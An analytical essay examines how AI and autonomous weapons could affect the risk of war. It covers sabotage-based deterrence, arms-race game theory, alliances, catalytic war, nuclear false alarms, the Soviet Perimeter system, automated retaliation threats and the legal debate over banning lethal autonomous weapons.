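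Fearon doubts that AI will shift power that much. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task, would probably leave nuclear-armed states able to retaliate. Such states have less to fear from richer neighbours. North Korea, for example, has about 2% of China's population, yet no state invades it. He adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Shifts in power should therefore come more slowly than the software improves, which gives diplomats more time. He judges the danger of sudden wonder weapons too small to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks.

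This argument is persuasive for the nuclear powers, but most states have no nuclear weapons. It also depends on what AI can actually do, while another contributor, Karl Mueller of RAND, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to become unbeatable next year has the same motive to attack as A in the example.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance by sabotage

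In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that that motive could be a source of stability. They expect that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for instance with cyber attacks on its data centres. If every government knows this, none should try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff.

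The threat must be predictable to be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and building data centres away from cities as conditions for this, but few of them are in place today.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A state must therefore notice the rival's attempt in time, and a decisive advance in software may look like ordinary research. Mueller also points out that many forms of sabotage can stay secret. A victim unsure who was responsible can't retaliate with confidence, so the saboteur has less reason to hold back.

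Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They expect the threats to come anyway and think the useful question is how to make them less dangerous. Their prediction is reasonable. Iran's nuclear programme, the closest precedent, suggests that sabotage may not be enough. Years after Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, and Iran responded with missiles.

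The number of parties matters because a single nervous government can start a conflict. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking. With five rivals who judge separately, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 41%. If they share intelligence, the chance will be lower because their mistakes will overlap, though they might then all make the same mistake.

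### Is the arms race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the competition in military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In this version, two states decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The numbers are each state's ranking of the outcomes, from worst (1) to best (4), with state A's first.

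| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore builds in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 2, when each would have had 3 if both had held back.

This becomes a different game if building alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the weapons are unreliable or because rivals would attack the builder. A then prefers to hold back if B does, and builds only out of fear that B will. In such a game, states that can check on each other may be able to cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that checking doesn't change the payoffs, since each player would still build if the other did. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, checking doesn't help, because A wants to build even if it is certain that B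 won't.

An agreement is harder to maintain when more states are party to it. If each state independently has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two states and 63% with nine.

States' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 mostly fits the bottom-right cell of the table, where everybody builds. The United States planned a command for autonomous warfare, China paraded uncrewed submarines and aircraft, and Russia and Ukraine tested drones that choose their own targets. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

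But states would build in both games if they expected others to build, so this doesn't show which game they are playing. A major power could test this by visibly holding back and seeing what rivals do, but none of the states leading in these weapons has tried. The older case of biological weapons is discouraging. The United States gave them up in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme in the 1970s after signing a treaty that banned them. In the treaty talks on lethal autonomous weapons, states did agree in November 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in November 2026 to spend two more years developing one. Pure defectors might not have bothered, but agreeing has been easy so far because no state has had to give up a weapon.

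States also develop some autonomous weapons for reasons that have little to do with matching a rival's arsenal. Ukraine wants drones that survive jamming, and would want them even if Russia had none. Paul Scharre disputes that there is an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget. He sees a competition to make the best use of the technology, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in an interview that he expected warfare by large swarms to arrive over the next several decades. The spending figure is a useful corrective, but a small budget can still change a large force because software is cheap to copy.

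Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are most likely to misjudge each other then, so a quick and open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a state that thinks it is ahead has good reasons to hide its progress.

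### How allies join a fight

An alliance can turn a small clash into a large one. China and the Philippines both claim Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where the Philippines keeps a few marines on a grounded ship. Chinese vessels have rammed Philippine boats and sprayed them with water cannon. A 1951 treaty commits the United States to act if someone attacks Philippine forces or public vessels in the Pacific, and President Ferdinand Marcos said in 2024 that a wilful killing of a Filipino at the shoal would come very close to an act of war. The treaty does not specify whether it covers uncrewed vessels. If China sank an uncrewed Philippine boat, Manila, Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether the treaty applied.

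Kempkey and colleagues divide the route from a smaller conflict to a war between great powers into four parts: how often smaller conflicts start, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often they fail to defuse that pressure. Smaller conflicts start often, with 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Great powers apparently seldom failed to defuse the pressure during the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the superpowers.

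They put this down to crisis management more than to low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, direct lines to each other, and clients who were only loosely under their control, so a client's attack did not automatically count as the patron's. AI could weaken each of these safeguards. A patron that supplies the drones, targeting software and satellite data will find it harder to deny responsibility for the strikes. Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that this route will make great-power war more probable, but accept that the increase may be small.

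Their account of India and Pakistan is a reason for some caution. They write that the two countries now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, but the two already had them in the war of 1971, when the Soviet Union backed India and the United States and China backed Pakistan. The United States even sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, but the great powers did not fight each other, so patrons on both sides are clearly not enough to cause a wider war.

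### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones, and about 20 flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four of them. It was the first time since the full-scale invasion of 2022 that NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over a member's territory. Nobody died. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap machines of foam and plywood that Russia mostly uses as decoys.

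Governments disagreed about whether the incursion was deliberate. Poland said it was. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and its ally Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, which the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly rejected. Poland's account seems more likely, because twenty drones are a lot to stray in one night, but no public evidence settles the question.

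In this case, a third state and its allies fired on one side's weapons in a war they had not joined. Tusk told parliament that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the promise of mutual defence. Two days later NATO announced that it would send more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank, and the war did not spread.

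The drones that entered Polish airspace followed preset routes and, as far as anyone has shown, did not choose targets, so they were not autonomous weapons. People decided to shoot them down, and the defenders attacked only what was in Polish airspace, whereas a system that also fired at launch sites would have hit Russia.

A deadlier incident in November 2022 could easily have led Poland's allies to blame the wrong country. A missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports said it was Russian. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought it had probably been a Ukrainian air-defence missile that went astray. Ukraine had not meant to bring NATO into the war, but a state that wanted to do so might try to stage a similar incident.

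### Third parties who want a war

A catalytic war is a war that a third party provokes between two states. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might start one between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none occurred. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital tools have made such a war more plausible, because a group no longer needs a nuclear weapon to provoke a war between two nuclear powers.

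*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, James Johnson's summary of his own work for the Modern War Institute, gives three invented scenarios. In the first, an armed group attacks the computers of two rival states and makes each attack look like the other state's work. In the second, an armed group floods social media with fake satellite images of moving missile launchers. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's generals planning a surprise attack, then slips it into the systems that a third state's analysts rely on. Horowitz and colleagues add a scenario with autonomous weapons, in which an outsider could hack one side's system during a limited war and make it attack something that both sides had so far spared.

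Johnson's real example is milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. His public reply to a fake threat is worrying, but he went no further than a tweet, and the matter ended when Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious.

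As more states arm, there are more outsiders who might use a cyber attack to provoke a war between two others. Each pair among *n* states has *n* − 2 such outsiders, so the number of combinations of a pair and an outsider grows faster than the number of pairs, from none with two states to 30 with five and 252 with nine. Nearly all of these combinations can be ignored, because few outsiders would gain from such a war and fewer could be sure of escaping it. The instigator would also have to stay hidden. The plan is possible because cyber attackers are hard to identify, but that difficulty usually makes a careful government wait before it responds. The plan is most likely to work during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and automated defences are on.

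### When more parties make war less likely

Additional states can also deter, mediate or form alliances that nobody wants to attack. NATO's members have never fought a full-scale war with each other, although Greece and Turkey came close in 1974. If every pair of states carried the same risk of war, the alliance would be dangerous, because its 32 members form 496 pairs. Finland and Sweden added 61 of those pairs when they joined, but hardly anyone thinks this made a war between members more likely.

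Deterrence on behalf of allies has a mixed record. Kempkey and colleagues cite political scientist Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41% of them. Huth chose cases in which someone was already threatening the ally, so the figure leaves out alliances that deterred adversaries from making threats at all. Better weapons might strengthen deterrence. The RAND dissertation on robots and war advises the United States to invest in technology that improves its chance of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, which would make its promises to defend others more believable. It warns against concentrating on technology that makes fighting cheaper, which could tempt both sides to fight.

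Outsiders can also stop a war that two parties could not end alone. After five days of fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in July 2025, Malaysia hosted talks that produced a ceasefire, while Trump threatened to suspend trade negotiations with both countries. Fighting resumed that December, so the mediation paused the conflict for a few months but did not settle it. If a clash began with a mine or a misfiring drone, a pause of that length may be enough to find out what happened.

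The evidence that AI increases the risk is limited. CSIS criticizes researchers for exploring such claims mostly through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to hopes that AI will make deterrence more stable.

RAND researchers examined six ways AI could lead to war: shifts in the balance of power, preventive war, lower barriers to aggression, upheaval at home, accidents, and bad advice from software. RAND's summary does not rank them, and the researchers do not expect any of them to trigger a major war directly. Preventive war and shifts in the balance of power depend most on the number of parties, because every government has to guess how strong each of the others will be in a few years. Preventive war probably deserves the most concern between states with large digital arsenals, because a false belief about a rival's progress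 is enough to cause it. Accidents seem a greater worry where many armed drones operate close together, as they do around Ukraine. The restraints RAND relies on, such as nuclear deterrence and leaders who manage crises, protect some pairs of states much better than others, and nuclear deterrence does not apply between Thailand and Cambodia, which have no nuclear weapons.

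## How autonomous and AI systems affect nuclear risk

Even between nuclear-armed states, AI and autonomous weapons could weaken deterrence by threatening second-strike capability or by making a mistaken launch more likely. Software could help an enemy find the submarines and mobile missiles a state relies on for retaliation, and conventional drones could damage nuclear forces. A warning system could report an attack that is not happening. A government that fears any of this could also automate retaliation.

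### False warnings

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. His crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's images did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

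Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Soviet investigators later blamed software that had misread difficult lighting. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that clouds had reflected sunlight at the satellite.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers it extremely unlikely that the false alarm Petrov handled would have led to nuclear war, although popular accounts credit him with preventing one. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed it. Even if they had all believed it, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. The General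 Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had decided against launching on warning alone, partly because its radars would have detected incoming missiles too late.

Podvig (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022) still gives Petrov credit, because Petrov could not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm. Podvig's account is more convincing than the legend because it follows the procedures. But hardly any Soviet documents on such accidents are available, and nobody knows how well the procedures would have worked if the leadership had panicked.

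Soviet officers were used to faulty equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. More reliable technology could weaken this healthy suspicion. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a warning system always detects one but also raises a false alarm every ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms are real, so an officer who doubts them all will nearly always be right. If AI cuts false alarms to one every thousand years, half of all alarms are real, and officers have good reason to believe them. The change still reduces the overall danger unless officers become more than a hundred times more likely to act on each false alarm.

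An AI warning system could start a nuclear war only if it made a mistake, people believed it, and a government launched before anything exploded. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones, and that an enemy might fool it. But armed forces test such systems strictly, and software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

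Leaders may need that time to verify an attack and choose a response. According to AI Frontiers, they traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes for this, but manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut that time to less than ten. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a ballistic missile launch, and in 2024 Russia extended this to mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain and doubts that Russia's basic procedures have changed.

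### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so several states also put missiles on submarines or trucks. Drones could watch the trucks for long periods, seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, and AI could combine the data quickly enough to guide an attack.

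An attacker would need extraordinary accuracy to destroy every mobile launcher. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 60%. A few surviving launchers can do terrible damage. Podvig cites a Soviet document's assumption that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

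The calculation treats each launcher separately, but a good decoy might save many at once and a hacked network might expose them all. Horowitz describes further obstacles that better AI alone would not solve. An attacker has to track every launcher at the same time, send the locations to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Underwater drones have little power, and communication through seawater is difficult. Monitoring even a narrow passage would take a very large number of sensors.

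Fear of such an attack could still cause harm long before one became possible. A government that thought its submarines could be detected might disperse its weapons, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire early. A rival could not easily reassure that government without revealing the limits of its own sensors.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia on trucks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

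Human pilots steered the drones over a radio link. Ukraine's security service said software took over when some drones lost the signal, but people had chosen the targets. The operation is therefore better evidence about cheap drones than about fully autonomous ones.

Russia called the attack terrorism, and Putin told Trump that he would have to respond. On the night of 5 June, Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, by Ukraine's count, and described this as retaliation. But it had sent 472 drones the night before Ukraine's attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the later bombardment was a response. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul as planned on 2 June, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

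Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. The attack on the bombers gave Russia weak grounds for invoking it. Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them an ordinary military target, and its submarines and land-based missiles could still retaliate. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow.

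An attack by a nuclear-armed state on missile launchers or warning radars would be more dangerous, because the victim might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. The public evidence does not clearly support this claim. India hit an air base near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but denied striking a suspected nuclear site at Kirana Hills.

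This route would lead to nuclear war only if the attack did enough damage, or looked threatening enough, to convince the victim that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. That is unlikely for a state with a large and varied arsenal, but more likely for one with a few dozen weapons at a handful of sites.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, the retaliation system that Medvedev called "Dead Hand" in his quarrel with Trump. Experts disagree about how much of the decision to retaliate it left to people.

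According to accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collected, officers would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system would check for contact with the General Staff. If nobody there stopped it within a set period of between 15 minutes and an hour, it would transfer launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Special rockets could then transmit launch orders directly to missile silos.

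RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period, after warning the enemy. But documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. The two descriptions partly overlap, because an officer in a bunker could launch without the national leadership. It is unknown how much freedom that officer would have had, or how the system works today.

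Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on the system, told Thompson (2009) that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could turn it on and wait, rather than launch at once for fear of dying before they could respond. If the warning turned out to be a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, the system would stand down.

An accidental launch by a dead-hand system would require several conditions at once. Someone would have to have activated the system, its sensors would have to report a nuclear explosion, and contact with the leadership would have to fail. If officers still had to approve the launch, they would also have to believe the reports. War makes some of these conditions more likely to coincide. CSIS warns that an attack meant to blind an enemy's military networks could set off such a system.

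### Why automation can make a threat more credible

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. In the 1960s the American economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. Automatic launch would remove a leader's choice in the same way.

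Automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable but also more dangerous. Suppose a country rates the harm of giving in at 20 and the harm of a nuclear strike at 100. It should give in if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20%. The threat will therefore fail if it depends on a leader who seems only 10% likely to carry it out, but it will succeed if a machine is 90% likely to do so. If the machine also has a 2% chance of launching by mistake each week, the chance of a mistaken launch over a ten-week crisis is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even if the other country gives in on the first day.

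Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such threats would work on people in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Participants first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russia's warning systems detect the attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the AI system is on.

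The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Each member of the public saw one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs saw both in random order. The second and third surveys left out a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

Explicit threats worked better than ambiguous ones. In the first survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%. Support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had a less consistent effect:

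| Automated threat compared with Putin deciding | Public, first survey | Public, second survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

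The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, but they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The survey did not test either explanation.

These results suggest that automation might help a state make nuclear threats, but the advantage is uncertain. In a real crisis, Britain might not know whether the system was on, or might suspect a hidden override. Survey respondents also face no risk when they answer. Explicit threats also worked against Russia by increasing the British public's support for military spending.

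### The CSIS simulations

CSIS studied what happens when officials do not know how much AI a nuclear-armed rival uses. In early 2023 it ran two exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening a small ally. CSIS randomly divided the players into a group that knew the extent of the rival's military AI and a group that did not. The rival's scripted moves became more violent over three rounds, from a crisis to widespread conventional strikes that hit early-warning radars.

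The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategies or their estimates of the nuclear risk. Most players in both groups combined military steps with diplomatic or economic ones. In the last round, however, the players who did not know about the rival's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. They argued that a decisive blow would make up for what they did not know and prevent something worse.

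CSIS concludes that the results contradict the view that AI inherently leads to escalation, but they cannot show this because neither group faced a rival without AI. The groups were also small, with about fourteen players each, so a statistical test would probably miss even a rise from 30% to 60% in the share choosing a particular response. The finding about stronger attacks is more useful, though it also needs repeating with more players. It suggests that secrecy about military AI could make a conventional war worse even if AI has no role in nuclear weapons systems.

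### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

Horowitz argues that a nuclear-armed state's interest in autonomous systems depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A confident state gains little from systems that are faster but less reliable, while a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more reason to risk using them. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted. Autocrats' distrust of their own soldiers could add to the temptation.

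Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, fits this pattern to some extent. Russia worries about American missile defences and relies heavily on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. The United States chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 nuclear bomber. An uncrewed weapon that can stay at sea for a long time might make a state more confident of its ability to retaliate, but it would have no crew to notice if something went wrong.

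This argument is reassuring about the United States today, but much less so about the states most likely to automate. A government that feels safe now may also begin to find automatic retaliation appealing if a rival's drones and sensors seem to be getting better at finding its submarines. Advances in tracking could therefore increase nuclear risk even if they never made a successful first strike possible.

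AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders are too sure of their own judgment to give up the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are especially unwilling to share power. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It considers arms races, misjudgments and shorter decision times more serious dangers than a delegated launch.

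The Soviet leadership's reluctance to make Perimeter fully automatic supports this view. The Chinese documents are weaker evidence, since a government would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war may see automation as a way to keep control, because the machine would carry out the leader's wishes after death. In the wargames on nuclear command that Schneider and colleagues ran, some teams planned automated launches for similar reasons. Even leaders who keep the final decision could rely on poor AI advice, a danger that the simulated crises with language models illustrate.

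### What governments have promised

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States did so in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. China did so in a joint statement by Xi and Biden in November 2024. Horowitz does not list Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea as having made this promise.

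None of these promises is a treaty with inspections. The United States has made the strongest domestic commitments. In its 2022 nuclear policy, it promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision about nuclear use, and a defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. Congress can change the law, and a new administration can replace the policy.

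Kimball calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means or how to hold anyone to it. The promises mainly concern the decision to launch, although the American policy also refers to "informing" the president. They do not stop AI from misreading a radar signal, leaving a peaceful option off a leader's list or guiding conventional drones to a missile base. They also set no minimum time for the person to decide. Even Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, might comply with them, because an officer in a bunker would still have had to assess the situation before launching.

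## The debate over banning or restricting lethal autonomous weapons

The promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons do not cover drones that select human targets on their own. Nearly all governments accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those laws are enough.

### Ban, restrict or rely on existing law

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups launched in 2013, initially demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. A ban that broad could also cover the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, which hardly anyone wants to remove. Many campaigners now concentrate on weapons that attack people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to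 global ban on killer robots*).

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that attack people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. Their users would have to limit how long, how far and how often the weapons could attack, and be able to step in and switch them off.

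Russia and the United States prefer to rely on existing law, which Washington would supplement with voluntary guidelines. The three positions would treat some weapons very differently:

| | Total ban | Red Cross proposal | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles | Illegal unless exempt | Legal, with limits | Legal |
| Harpy drone searching for radars | Illegal | Legal only with limits on area and time, no civilians nearby and a way to call it off | Legal if its users take enough care, with no fixed limits |
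| Drone that attacks any person in an area | Illegal | Illegal | Legal only if its user has good reason to expect that it will hit fighters and spare civilians |

Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. This approach may require much less of states than the similar Red Cross proposal. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, so a state can accept the first tier without giving up anything. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would be a real concession, because it would apply even to a drone that never hit a civilian.

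### What the law requires now

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, has three main rules for attacks. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and reduce civilian harm. Attackers must also spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

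A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rules of distinction and proportionality and obliges its members to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept that these two rules bind them. States review their own weapons and rarely publish the results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. A software update can also change what a weapon does after it has passed review.

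These rules apply to people and states, and states in the CCW's expert group agreed in 2019 that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Autonomy complicates this by separating a person's decision from the attack. Suppose a commander sends out a drone at noon to destroy tanks on a road at any time in the next six hours. The road holds only tanks when the commander judges the risk to civilians, but by four o'clock refugees are walking among them. Existing law sets no limit on how long the commander's judgment remains valid.

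Many states want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase is easy to support because it doesn't specify what form that control must take. A person might exercise control by approving each target, by watching the weapon and being ready to switch it off, or by setting careful limits on it the day before. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is formally in control, but many people would not call that control meaningful.

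Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states backed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. They still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance on obeying the law but not a legal requirement. India and Israel questioned whether it would apply during design, deployment and use alike.

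Both sides of the treaty debate are in a slightly awkward position. If the law already requires human control, a treaty would mostly restate an existing duty. If it does not, the law that opponents of a treaty call sufficient allows a weapon to attack without such control, as long as its user could expect its attacks to comply with the other rules. The opponents' problem seems more serious, since restating a disputed duty in a treaty would at least settle the dispute.

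### Arguments that better technology could answer

Critics say that software cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. The danger to civilians depends largely on where an army uses it. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. In a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, it would mark 95 fighters and 100 civilians for attack. In a valley with the same 100 fighters and 50 civilians, it would still mark 95 fighters but, on average, less than one civilian.

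The example is a better argument for limiting where armies use such weapons than for banning them entirely. Recognising a tank is also much easier than recognising a fighter. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man carrying a rifle may be a guerrilla or a farmer guarding his goats. Lawyers disagree about some of these cases, so engineers have no agreed answer to train the software on.

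Supporters of autonomy reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes too. A machine can wait until someone shoots before it responds. A weapon that steers itself to a vehicle may also need less explosive than an artillery barrage aimed at the whole road. These are good reasons not to assume that people are safer. But precision only means hitting the chosen point, so a very precise weapon can still destroy the wrong house. Armies have also published no battlefield data that would let anyone compare the error rates of autonomous weapons and soldiers.

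Proportionality is harder for software to judge than distinction because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common measure. No formula gives the number of civilian deaths that would be excessive for destroying a bridge, because that depends on the bridge's value to the commander's plan, which may change within an hour. Commanders already use software to estimate likely civilian deaths, and an autonomous weapon could carry a limit set by a person, such as attacking only if it detects nobody nearby. Such a limit is sensible for short missions against isolated targets, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the weapon searches, because the circumstances that justified it change.

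### What a perfect weapon would not solve

If a weapon never malfunctioned and always attacked exactly what its user had specified, most of the argument about distinction would disappear, along with many of the accidents that worry critics. The argument about proportionality would partly remain, because somebody would still have to decide how much harm was acceptable, and when.

A perfect weapon would also greatly weaken the accountability argument. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, since neither chose the act or could predict it, and pointless to punish the machine. This problem is most serious when a weapon acts in ways its users did not expect. A perfect weapon would do what somebody had told it to do, and investigators could identify that person from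 its records.

Defenders of existing law add that a state is responsible for what its forces do, whichever weapon they use, and that courts can punish a commander who launches a weapon recklessly. But punishing individuals is hard even when people control every step. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members, but nobody faced criminal charges, because investigators found that the crew had not known they were firing at a hospital. Autonomy would probably make punishment harder still, because everyone involved could also say they had not known what the weapon would do.

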